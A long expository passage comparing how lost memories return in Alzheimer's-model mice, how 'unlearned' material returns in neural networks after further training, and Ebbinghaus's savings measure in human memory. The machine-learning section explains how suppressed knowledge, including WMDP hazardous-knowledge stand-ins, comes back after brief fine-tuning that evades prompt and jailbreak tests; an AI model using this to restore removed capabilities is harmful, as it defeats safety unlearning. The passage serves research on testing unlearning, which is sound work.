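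In mice with Alzheimer's-like disease, activating engram cells with light restored a memory only temporarily. Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's*, studied seven-month-old mice that had not yet developed amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease. These mice feared a box an hour after receiving shocks there but not a day later. When light activated their engram cells, they froze as much as healthy mice did (9 mice in each group). They again failed to remember the shocks when returned to the training box the next day, and several more rounds of light did not change that.

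The researchers then aimed the light instead at the fibres that carry signals from the entorhinal cortex to the dentate gyrus, stimulating only fibres from cells active during training. Bursts at 100 pulses a second strengthened the synapses between those fibres and the engram cells. The engram cells regained a normal number of spines, and the mice remembered the box without light for at least six days after training. The same treatment also restored memory for a place to avoid and for the location of objects.

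Firing the engram cells directly had bypassed their weakened inputs without repairing them. When Roy and colleagues applied the strengthening protocol to a large share of the entorhinal fibres, regardless of what the cells had done during training, memory did not improve. This partly answers an objection in a 2026 review, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, that light also changes the activity of neurons outside the engram, so those neurons may contribute to the recovery. If a general boost to the region were enough, the broader stimulation should have worked too. Killing the treated engram cells also reduced the recovered fear, as expected if the memory depended on them.

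*Chemogenetic manipulation of learning-tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits* (2025) reports a similar result using a drug instead of light. The drug activated neurons in the entorhinal cortex that the researchers had tagged during learning. Memory improved in the Alzheimer's mice, and dendritic spines grew larger and more mature.

The relevance of these mice to Alzheimer's disease is less certain. In a comment on Alzforum, a news and discussion site for Alzheimer's research, a scientist at Japan's RIKEN Center for Brain Science objected that patients diagnosed with early Alzheimer's already have tau pathology (abnormal deposits of another protein) and dying neurons. By that definition, the mice do not model early Alzheimer's. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that storage may fail as the disease advances. Their nine-month-old mice, which had plaques, could not remember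 the box even an hour after training, which suggests they never stored the memory properly.

One session of light was enough after sleep loss, but several were not enough in the Alzheimer's mice. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sleep loss leaves a social memory just below the threshold for recall, so a single reactivation can restore it. They had expected to need roflumilast too, because in earlier work on spatial memory only the combination of light and drug had a lasting effect. Social memories may also depend on different brain regions or different signals within cells. These explanations are still guesses, because the studies differ in the kind of memory, the cause of the amnesia and the details of the stimulation.

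### Weakened connections

Both failures could come from weak connections into the engram. Sungmo Park and colleagues, whose peptide reversed artificial silencing in healthy mice, also studied a mouse model of Alzheimer's. According to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience, engram neurons in these mice removed too many receptors containing GluA2 from their synapses. These receptors respond to glutamate, the chemical most excitatory neurons use to signal. An engram neuron with fewer of them responds more weakly to the sights and smells of the place where the mouse learned.

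The peptide stops cells from removing their receptors, and its effect on recall lasted. It works only when the engram is active enough, as it was while the memory was first stabilising, during an attempt to recall it, and under light. This makes the treatment selective, strengthening the memory in use and leaving others alone. Receptor removal may explain why light alone failed in the Alzheimer's mice of the 2016 study. Light makes the engram cells fire, but the connections weaken again if the cells keep removing their receptors.

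Drug-induced amnesia fits the same explanation. Restoring access to a memory requires strengthening synapses, and in the Alzheimer's mice that repair required new proteins.

### Active suppression

A memory with strong connections could also be unreachable because something else suppresses it. Recall should then return as soon as the suppression stops, without rebuilding of synapses. Stimulating engram cells with light does not distinguish suppression from weak connections, since strong enough stimulation could overcome either.

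Some of the best evidence for suppression comes from Yi Zhong's laboratory at Tsinghua University. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory* (2019), Lv, Liu and colleagues gave mice a single shock in a box. The memory stayed stable for a week and faded by day 14. Rac1 activity in the hippocampus had risen by the first day, stayed high through day 11 and returned to normal by day 14. The training also increased α2-chimaerin, a protein that restrains Rac1, so learning appears to start both a process that weakens recall and one that protects it.

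To test cause and effect, the researchers put a light-activated form of Rac1 into engram cells in CA1. They switched it on on day four, and 90 minutes later the mice froze much less. The memory recovered on its own by day seven, or within three hours if the mice were injected with a Rac1 inhibitor. A week of daily inhibitor injections starting on day 14 also restored a memory that had faded naturally. Such fast recovery after artificial forgetting is hard to explain if Rac1 erases the memory.

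The recovery of the naturally faded memory is more puzzling. Rac1 activity had already returned to normal by day 14, so excess activity was no longer suppressing the memory. Perhaps the earlier excess had weakened the synapses and the inhibitor allowed them to recover. In that case, an active process caused the forgetting, but weakened synapses maintained it. Lv and colleagues also saw the activity of PAK proteins, which Rac1 activates, rise as memory fell. This conflicts with the experiment in drug-treated mice, where permanently active PAK1 helped amnesic mice remember. The conflict is unresolved, but the timing, the amount or the state of the cells may matter more than whether the protein is active.

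Zhong's laboratory has since proposed that separate cells drive forgetting. According to Tsinghua University's announcement of *Identification of an engram ensemble mediating memory forgetting* (2026), learning recruits two groups of neurons in the dentate gyrus. Researchers tag one group through the gene *Fos*, as in the earlier experiments, and reactivating it promotes recall. The other group depends on the gene *Npas4*, and reactivating it causes forgetting. Raising or lowering the *Npas4* group's activity shifted the *Fos* group's response in the opposite direction. Whether the mouse remembers therefore depends on the balance between the two groups, so recall can be complete, partial or absent.

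In this account, Rac1 acts on the forgetting group without disturbing the learned information. Zhong's group also attributes memory problems in mouse models of Alzheimer's and autism mainly to faults in the forgetting group. Roy and Park instead trace the failure to weak synapses on the memory cells. The two explanations could be connected if the forgetting group weakens those synapses. To help decide between them, researchers could silence the forgetting group in Alzheimer's mice and then measure the spines and receptors of the memory cells. If recall returned while the synapses stayed weak, weak synapses could not have been the main obstacle.

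Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, can sometimes help an animal recall a memory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Unsilenced inhibitory cortical ensemble gates remote memory retrieval*, studied older memories in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They recorded individual neurons in mice while using patterned light to control selected ones. A subset of inhibitory neurons became persistently active when mice retrieved a dormant memory, and artificially stimulating these neurons could bring the memory back. The neurons might help by quieting competing activity or other inhibitory cells that hold the memory back. In both cases, recall would depend on cells that control access to the memory as well as on those that store it.

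### Forgetting as a form of learning

If the brain spends effort on making memories unreachable, forgetting may be useful. O'Leary and colleagues propose that a mouse keeps a memory accessible for as long as its surroundings suggest that the memory is relevant. They describe this with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of how animals learn from surprise. The model gives the link between a box and an object a strength *V*. After each experience it updates that strength:

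new *V* = *V* + α · (*outcome* − *V*)

The outcome is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, which can differ for positive and negative errors. If the object is missing, the error is negative and the strength shrinks to (1 − α) times its previous value. For mice in ordinary cages, the best-fitting α for negative errors was 0.07, which would leave 36 percent of the strength after 14 updates. The estimate was 0.01 for mice given the Rac1 inhibitor, which would leave 87 percent, and 0 for mice in enriched cages. The researchers assumed a rate of 0.5, which halves the strength with each update, to reproduce the rapid forgetting after empty-box visits or Rac1 activation.

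The model summarises many experiments with few numbers, but it only modestly supports the theory behind it. If the object never reappears, the formula produces the same smooth decline as a memory that decays with time, so the forgetting curve cannot show that prediction errors cause the decline. O'Leary and colleagues compared their model with one that predicts random forgetting, which is easy to outperform. The experiment that silenced engram cells in the empty box is better evidence because the same amount of time passed for both groups.

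The model also doesn't explain how a forgotten memory stays intact, because it has one number for the memory's strength and no separate store for the memory itself. The researchers simulated a reminder by adding a positive prediction error, which raised the strength again. A mouse with some strength left would then recover sooner than a mouse starting from zero because it still had a weak memory, not because a complete memory had become accessible again. The evidence that forgotten engrams survive comes from the experiments with light and reminders.

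There is good evidence that forgetting responds to experience. *Active forgetting and neuropsychiatric diseases*, a 2024 review, also concludes that learning triggers several forgetting pathways, including Rac1. But in a 2026 preprint, *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, exploring somewhere new made mice forget an object's location only if it happened while the memory still depended on protein synthesis. None of these experiments shows that forgetting benefits the mouse. To show that, researchers would have to find that mice that forget outdated information cope better when their surroundings change than mice that cannot forget it.

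### Old memories and human memories

The infant memories had gone 46 days without recall, the memories of objects two weeks and the social memories less than a week. These are short periods for a laboratory mouse, which can live for about two years, and a memory that survives for weeks may still disappear over months. The 2024 review on active forgetting suggests that different mechanisms act on memories of different ages, so blocking Rac1 might do little for an old memory.

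Old memories may also change before they disappear. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises a study by Golbabaei and colleagues, who found that newly born neurons gradually make dentate gyrus engrams less specific, so that mice generalise their fear from one box to others. Activating such an engram with light could still make a mouse freeze after the memory had lost much of its detail. The social-memory experiment, in which mice had to recognise one of two strangers, is a better model for testing old memories than freezing alone.

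Researchers cannot currently repeat these experiments in people. The method requires genetic changes and optical fibres in the brain, and the tag must be in place before learning, so it could not reach a memory that a patient has already lost. *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, a 2025 review of sudden memory loss in people, discusses recovering lost memories only as a future possibility. Roflumilast would be easier to test in people because it needs no tag and regulators have already approved it for other uses. In the sleep-deprived mice, though, it helped only when they received it shortly before the test or during the sleep deprivation.

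## How unlearned material returns in neural networks

Light, drugs and reminders can bring back memories that a mouse seems to have lost. A little further training can likewise bring back material that a neural network seems to have unlearned, sometimes even when the training data contains none of that material. Whether this works depends partly on what the unlearning changed.

### What unlearning methods change

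*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, divides the methods into two families. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by corrupting the prompt or editing activations. The material stays in the weights, so these methods can only suppress it. Weight-based methods train the model further, which could in principle delete material from the weights. They differ from one another in what the training acts on.

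Researchers call the simplest method, running training backwards on the forget set *F*, gradient ascent. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set *R*:

total loss = −(loss on *F*) + α · (loss on *R*)

α sets the weight of *R*. The forget term has no natural stopping point. Cutting the probability of a word from 0.01 to 0.0001 still raises its loss from 4.6 to 9.2, even after the model has stopped producing the word. A model that had never seen the passage would still give many of its words a fair probability.

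Other methods push the model's outputs away from those of the original model. SCRUB, for example, compares the probabilities *p* that the original model gives to each possible output with the probabilities *q* from the model in training. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. Training increases it on the forget set and reduces it on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation also takes the original model as its starting point and lowers the probability of each word in the forget set relative to what it was before. Some developers instead give the model something else to output, such as random labels, wrong answers or "I don't know".

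Other methods change internal representations, the patterns of activations that an input produces partway through the network. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes selected layers so that text from the forget set produces activations close to random noise in those layers, while other text produces the usual ones. Circuit Breakers turns the activations for the forget set away from their original direction.

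None of these objectives requires large changes to the weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that a small change near the output of a network can shift its answers drastically while leaving the deeper representations almost unchanged.

### An experiment with a retrained reference model

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights and learned to sort 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The forget set was 500 atypical pictures from the 5,000 in the airplane class. The researchers applied about ten unlearning methods, then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone for ten epochs, or passes through the data.

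After unlearning, the networks classified roughly half of the forgotten airplanes correctly. After the fine-tuning, networks treated with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random relabelling got almost all of them right, without seeing any of those pictures again. The reference model, retrained on only the other 49,500 pictures, also started at about 50 percent and stayed there after the same fine-tuning.

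Both numbers would be hard to interpret without the reference model. A network can recognise some odd airplanes from what it has learned about other airplanes, so the right target for unlearning is the accuracy it would have without training on the forget set, rather than zero or the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. The reference model also had the same extra training as the unlearned networks and did not improve, so their later rise in accuracy must come from something the forget set left in their weights, and not from the extra training alone.

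In another version, Siddiqui and colleagues put 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures back into the fine-tuning data and tested the networks on the rest. The reference model improved slightly, because training on one unusual airplane helps a network recognize others. This improvement is new learning, and it provides a baseline for the unlearned networks. When the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes, putting back even 100 of them did not help the reference model with the others, but many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100 percent.

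The experiment works only with atypical pictures. A network classifies an ordinary airplane correctly whether or not that picture was in its training data, so the reference model is already close to 100 percent accurate on typical pictures before any relearning. A perfect score on them is therefore not evidence of memory, just as a student who writes "cow" under "four-footed animals" may not remember it from the list. A random selection has the same problem, because most pictures are typical. One unlearning method, random relabelling, even made the network fail on typical airplanes that the reference model recognised easily. That failure is itself a sign that the network had once trained on them.

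The choice of reminder also affected recovery. A network treated with SCRUB recovered somewhat less when the researchers fine-tuned it on new pictures of the same ten classes instead of the retain set. The gap shrank as they added forgotten pictures to the fine-tuning data. This suggests that some of the recovery comes from general practice at classifying pictures, but pictures from the original training work better, perhaps because the network learned them together with the forgotten ones.

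### How far the weights move

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for a property of the unlearned network that would predict recovery before anyone attempts it. One candidate is the distance between the original weights θ and the unlearned weights θ′:

distance = √ Σ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²

The methods that failed worst, such as SCRUB and random relabelling, barely moved the weights. Methods that shrink the weights while fine-tuning on the retain set moved them further, and their networks recovered less of the unlearned material.

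The other candidate is linear mode connectivity. The researchers blended the two sets of weights in different proportions,

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ + t · θ′

and measured the accuracy of the network at each step from *t* = 0, the original, to *t* = 1, the unlearned version. Between the original and the retrained reference model, accuracy collapsed partway along, even though both had started from the same random weights. The two networks had found separate solutions. Between the original and a SCRUB network it did not collapse, so unlearning had made only a small detour from the old solution.

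The distance the weights moved predicted protection better than a collapse between the two networks did. One method deliberately created a collapse but moved the weights little, and it protected weakly on CIFAR-10. The same method protected well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, so the rule has exceptions. The ranking of methods also changed when the researchers doubled the network's size without adjusting the settings.

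Moving the weights far from their original values does not by itself show that the material is gone. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights far but leaves the network's computation unchanged. A small distance is more informative, because a network that has hardly moved from its original weights has probably not lost what they contained. Methods that push the weights further away resist relearning better, but in these experiments the most resistant networks also classified new pictures least accurately.

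### Relearning without the answers

Researchers had already seen such recovery in language models, though in conditions harder to control. Early tests often retrained the model on the same text it had unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise an experiment that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions those books answer, such as who Harry's friends are. They wanted relearning data that would help the model recover what it had unlearned without supplying the answers.

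In one test, researchers trained a model on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of them. They then retrained the model on part of the forget set, leaving out the title of one book by each author. Asked to name another famous book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", while the relearned model gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". In a similar test with Harry Potter, the researchers removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the relearning text, and the model still recovered her name. In both tests, relearning recovered the omitted text more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

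To find out when this works, Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of English first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" rose along with that of "Anthony", although the new data did not contain "Mark". After 17 steps of retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23 percent of tests if three times, and never if only once. Relearning one item therefore helps restore another to the extent that training had linked them.

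The same team reported results on WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after gradient ascent and 5.2 after relearning. These scores are weaker evidence than the results for the invented book titles, because the grader rated the answers' relevance, not their correctness, and the team did not compare them with answers from a model that had never had the knowledge.

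Deeb and Roger designed their experiment so that the relearning data would be of no use to a model without the knowledge. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer, 1948, only if the weights would have come out no different had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, their mutual information is zero:

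I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning has removed facts from a large model or only suppressed them, so researchers used an indirect test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning when one treaty was signed does not tell a model when some other event took place, so if accuracy on the fifth group rises, the retraining must have undone something that was suppressing all the facts together.

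They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights. As their measure they used

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate for facts the model had learned in its main training was at least 88 percent with every method that left other abilities largely intact. This held for historical dates, general knowledge questions and a version of WMDP. With RMU, accuracy on the historical dates came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to push accuracy on retained material down to 25 percent.

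The recovery rate makes partial recovery look larger than it is. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing gets 25 percent right. If the original model scores 80 percent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31 percent. This makes little difference at 88 percent, but it matters for the researchers' test with randomly generated birthdays. They taught the model these birthdays, which it could not have seen before, and then applied unlearning. With gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for the birthdays stayed below 35 percent, not far from guessing. The birthdays returned only after RMU.

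Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its main training does, so knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to remove. If so, experiments with invented facts make unlearning look safer than it is. But Hu's team recovered invented book titles after gradient ascent, and the model had also learned those through fine-tuning, so knowledge added this way can still survive unlearning.

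In a final test, the researchers checked whether retraining would detect hidden knowledge that they knew was present. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half, so the weights trained on the birthdays did not change. Accuracy fell to 35 percent after unlearning, then rose to 83 percent after retraining on other birthdays. Failure to recover knowledge would be less informative, because if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

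### Collapse and recovery

Xu and colleagues show that an unlearned model may not have permanently lost the material, even if it produces nonsense on every topic. They classify unlearning by whether relearning can reverse it and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that it also ruins what the model should keep. The aim is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

In one experiment, researchers ran 100 rounds of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, using a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned the model on the same forget set. They repeated the procedure with different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

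| Learning rate | Accuracy on | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Low | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Six times higher | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Six times higher | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Right after unlearning, both models were nearly useless. Their scores on a test of school mathematics had fallen from 39.6 percent to zero. The relearning data consisted of abstracts and code, yet after relearning, the model with the low learning rate scored 39.9 percent on the test, while the other stayed at zero.

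The researchers could tell the two cases apart from the models' internal representations before any relearning. For each layer, they took the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most and measured how far unlearning had shifted the average activation along them. The mean shift was about 133 in the model that never recovered and about 12 in the one that did, which agrees with the finding about weight distance in image classifiers. However, the numbers can't be compared across models. A version of Qwen recovered from a shift of 40, while a version of Llama did not recover from a smaller shift of 34.

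In a further run, a collapsed model had zero accuracy on the forget set. Paraphrases, jailbreaks and five forget-set examples in the prompt raised this to at most 0.03 percent, while fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set raised it to 67 percent. Fine-tuning on the same small amount of retain-set or unrelated text did almost nothing, but an amount equal to the whole forget set raised accuracy to 76 percent with retain-set text and 66 percent with unrelated text. A model can therefore pass every prompt-based test and still regain its old performance after a short training run.

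It is less certain how much of this recovery is memory. Fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the model that material. Xu and colleagues had no reference model retrained without the forget set, so they couldn't compare this recovery with first-time learning. The recovery with unrelated text may have come from repairing general language ability, which the collapsed model had lost and any ordinary text would help restore. A model with that ability can predict much of a scientific abstract it has never seen. So these experiments show that a collapse can be temporary, but not how much of the forget set survived it.

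The researchers found one method that came close to the aim, which changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and rose to only 31.5 percent after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, a considerable loss given that unlearning is meant to leave it intact. They call the result "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is justified because they tested relearning here only with retain-set or unrelated data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

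### Similar wording as a reminder

Relearning data need not contain the answers, and its topic seems to matter less than first reported. In a later benchmark from Hu's team, text about Harry Potter brought back more Harry Potter knowledge than text about wizards in general, and meaningless filler brought back the least. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the sets of text differed in size, so the model took more training steps on some than on others. With equal numbers of steps and the best result from each run, the advantage of the closer topic largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, filler worked about as well as the other text.

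They propose that similar wording matters more, and tested this on the invented authors of TOFU. After unlearning ten authors, they asked the model for each author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other contained questions in the same form, "What is the full name of the author born in…", about authors the model was meant to keep. To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character changes *d* needed to turn one into the other:

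similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

The similarly worded set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23. In one comparison, training on the similarly worded set brought back 20 percent of the names after 11 steps and 80 percent after 23. Training on the set about the same authors brought back none after 47 steps, even though its text included their names. There were only ten authors, so each name changes these percentages a lot, but the pattern was the same for gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and SCRUB.

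The names returned because unlearning had mainly suppressed the words that introduced them. Most answers to the name questions began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is", and ended with the name. Unlearning repeatedly trained the model against these opening words, so their loss rose much more than that of the names. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions restored the opening, and the names came back with it. When the researchers paraphrased the name questions before unlearning, so that no single wording dominated, far fewer names came back.

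Wording is unlikely to explain every case. Image classifiers also recovered, and photographs have no sentence structure. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to plain sentences and then retrained the model on multiple-choice questions, so the relearning data did not closely match the unlearned text. In the experiment with first names, both form and content affected recovery. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in 9 percent of tests and lists of English women's names in 20 percent. In all these cases, the relearning data may push the weights in nearly the same direction as the lost material would. Yoon and colleagues compared the two directions and found them much closer when the wording was similar than when the topic was shared.

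### Recovery or new learning?

These results leave room to doubt that the models recovered anything. The further training may have taught them the material again, or they may have inferred the answer from information they retained. For example, a model that has lost an author's nationality could infer it from the author's city of birth. Siddiqui and colleagues say they study images partly because language models can draw conclusions that go well beyond their training data.

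Hu's team left the answers out of the relearning data, so the model was not taught them directly, but it could still have inferred them from related text. If the facts are independent, a model can't infer the missing ones from those it is retaught, though it might still estimate an event's date from the history it has retained. Random birthdays can't be inferred in either way. When Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best accuracy on the untaught ones was 31.2 percent. This is slightly better than guessing, at least partly because it is the best result of many runs.

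The most complete check is a reference model that has the same retained knowledge and receives the same further training. Yoon and colleagues could use one because the invented authors had entered the model only through fine-tuning, which takes little compute to repeat without the ten authors. This reference model produced none of the names in up to 47 steps of fine-tuning on either relearning set. The names that came back in the unlearned model must therefore still have been in its weights.

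The unlearned model could also recover names without any further training. When given the question and the start of the standard answer, up to the word "is", it supplied the right name about 90 percent of the time, even at stages of unlearning where the question alone no longer worked. The opening words repeated the birthplace and date from the question and contained no part of the name. Like the category names on a student's test booklet, they were a better cue for information that was still available.

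These controls work for facts, especially invented ones. Deeb and Roger note that independent test items are hard to construct for a capability such as writing code, because practice on one problem helps with the next. Measuring how much of the improvement is new learning would require comparison with a model retrained without the relevant data. If a large model learned the capability in its main training, that means repeating that training.

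## Faster relearning as a sign of memory in people and animals

Psychologists used relearning to detect hidden memories long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure that compares the cost of learning something with the cost of learning it again later:

savings = (first learning cost − relearning cost) / first learning cost

If someone needs 20 minutes to learn a list and 12 minutes to relearn it a week later, the savings score is (20 − 12) / 20, or 40 percent. A score of 100 percent means that the person still knows the whole list, and zero means that relearning took as long as learning. The score can also be calculated from the number of repetitions instead of minutes. This measure works even if the person remembers nothing about the list, including having learned it.

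The formula compares people with their earlier selves, not with a learner who never had the material. If the person in the example has since practised on many other lists and can now learn a new one in 15 minutes, then 5 of the 8 minutes saved come from that practice and only 3 from memory of the original list.

### Ebbinghaus's lists

Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He invented nonsense syllables because real words and poems vary too much in what they bring to mind. He read rows of 13 syllables at 0.4 seconds per syllable until he could recite each row correctly twice in succession. He then relearned them after intervals of 20 minutes to 31 days. The experiment took seven months, with up to three sessions a day.

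Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros, then 22, as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning Dutch-sounding syllables. Murre and Dros compared his savings, meaning the time he saved in relearning, with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

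| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus lost more in the first hour than in the following month. The other three show roughly the same pattern, except for Dros's last figure, savings of 4 percent after 31 days. New lists took him on average 2.67 seconds longer with each day that passed, and he had learned the 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, so his relearning was compared with unusually quick first learning. The 4 percent is also based on repetitions. Measured in time, his savings were 9 percent, or about 14 percent after correcting for the gradual slowdown. That is still lower than the others,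 and Murre and Dros can only guess why.

### What the score measures

Under certain assumptions, savings equal the share of a memory's strength that remains. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, assume that studying adds strength at a constant rate ν. Learning a list in time *L* then gives it a strength of ν*L*, just enough to recite it. After a delay *t*, only a fraction *f*(*t*) of that strength is left, and relearning for a time *L*ₜ must make up the difference:

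ν*L* = ν*L* · *f*(*t*) + ν*L*ₜ

Dividing by ν*L* and rearranging gives (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L* = *f*(*t*), and the left side is the savings score. A score of 40 percent would mean that 40 percent of the strength remained, no matter how fast the person learns.

Another of Ebbinghaus's experiments supports the assumption of a constant rate. He read some lists a fixed number of times on one day and learned them by heart the next. Lists he had not read before took 1,270 seconds to learn, lists he had read 32 times took 863, and lists he had read 64 times took 454. The first 32 readings saved 407 seconds and the next 32 saved 409. A reading took about 40 seconds, so he normally needed about 32 readings to know such lists by heart. Readings beyond the 32nd would have made little difference to a recital on the first day, but they made relearning faster.

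However, the derivation describes a memory by a single number. Relearning could take the same time whether 40 percent of a trace is left or the whole trace is left but is hard to reach.

### Savings for items that people cannot recognise

In the 1970s Thomas Nelson, a psychologist at the University of Washington, developed a way of measuring savings that controls for practice. *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976) describes how people first learned up to 20 pairs of a number and a word, such as 56 and "car". Weeks later they saw the numbers and tried to recall the words. They then studied the pairs they had failed to recall, some unchanged and some altered.

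The best control items were made by re-pairing the numbers and words from forgotten pairs. If someone had forgotten both 44–"book" and 96–"chair", the new pairs would be 44–"chair" and 96–"book". The person had seen all these numbers and words before, so if the original pairs were easier to learn than the new ones, some link between the number and its word must have survived. In 1978 Nelson found savings even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise.

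Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that Nelson's procedure favoured savings over recognition, because his participants had learned the pairs through recall tests and people do better on the kind of test they have prepared for. So they had 35 students learn 20 number-noun pairs through recognition tests instead, choosing the right noun from five. Two to four weeks later, the students tried twice to recall the nouns. They then tried to match all the numbers with all the nouns on a sheet, which tested recognition without showing them the correct pairs.

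The students then studied a list of unchanged and re-paired items once. Among items they had previously neither recalled nor recognised, they now recalled 38.3 percent of the 248 unchanged pairs and 25.3 percent of the 249 re-paired ones. Nelson's result therefore held even with a procedure that favoured recognition.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Matching 20 numbers with 20 nouns is difficult, and an easier recognition test might have shown that people still remembered some of the pairs counted as forgotten. A surviving link between 44 and "book" could also interfere with learning to pair 44 with "chair", so part of the difference may come from slower learning of the new pairs. Someone who had never studied any of the pairs might then score between the old-pair and new-pair results. Faster relearning of old pairs and slower learning of new ones both require a surviving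 link, but only the faster relearning is savings.

Colin MacLeod extended the work to pictures in 1988, again using re-paired items as controls. He recalls in *The Six R's of Remembering* that savings appeared for items people had failed to recognise, but only when the test after relearning required recall. Since recognition seems to demand less retrieval, he suggested that relearning may help people retrieve a memory as well as store it. The evidence is mixed, because Groninger and Groninger also found savings on a recognition test after relearning, where people got 46.0 percent of unchanged pairs right and 33.7 percent of re-paired ones.

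The longest interval so far is 67 years. The psychologist Richard Atkinson had memorised lists of adjectives for experiments in his 1954 dissertation. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) had him relearn some of the lists, half in the original order and half scrambled. He correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, although he did not notice that the words came from his dissertation. The difference could be chance, because the study had only one person and two sessions, and Maxcey and colleagues call it only suggestive.

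### Reopened access or rebuilding

Savings has two possible explanations. The original trace may be intact, and relearning restores access to it, or the trace may have decayed, and relearning rebuilds it with the help of what is left. The difference matters for deletion because an intact trace still holds all the old information, including parts that the new lesson does not mention, while a decayed one may have lost some of it.

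Groninger and Groninger give an example that fits both explanations. A student might remember 49–"money" by thinking of the gold rush of 1849. Weeks later, 49 alone no longer reminds the student of the gold rush, but seeing 49 and "money" together does, and the student can use it to recall the word again. Alternatively, the link between the number and the word may have become too weak for the student to notice, and seeing the pair again strengthens it enough for recall.

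Testing which parts of a forgotten item survive can help separate the explanations. In 1976, MacLeod tested this with 23 people who knew English and French. They learned ten words in each language, each paired with a number, and an answer counted only if it was in the right language. Five weeks later, they relearned the list in a single language. Among pairs they had forgotten, they relearned "horse" about as easily whether the original word had been "cheval" or "horse". The experiment found a remaining trace of the forgotten words' meaning but none of their language.

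This looks like a partly decayed memory, but an intact one could produce the same result. Because the second list was entirely in one language, someone who recovered "cheval" could have translated it. Relearning scores alone are unlikely to distinguish the two explanations, so researchers have also looked for a difference in the nervous system.

### A test in sea slugs

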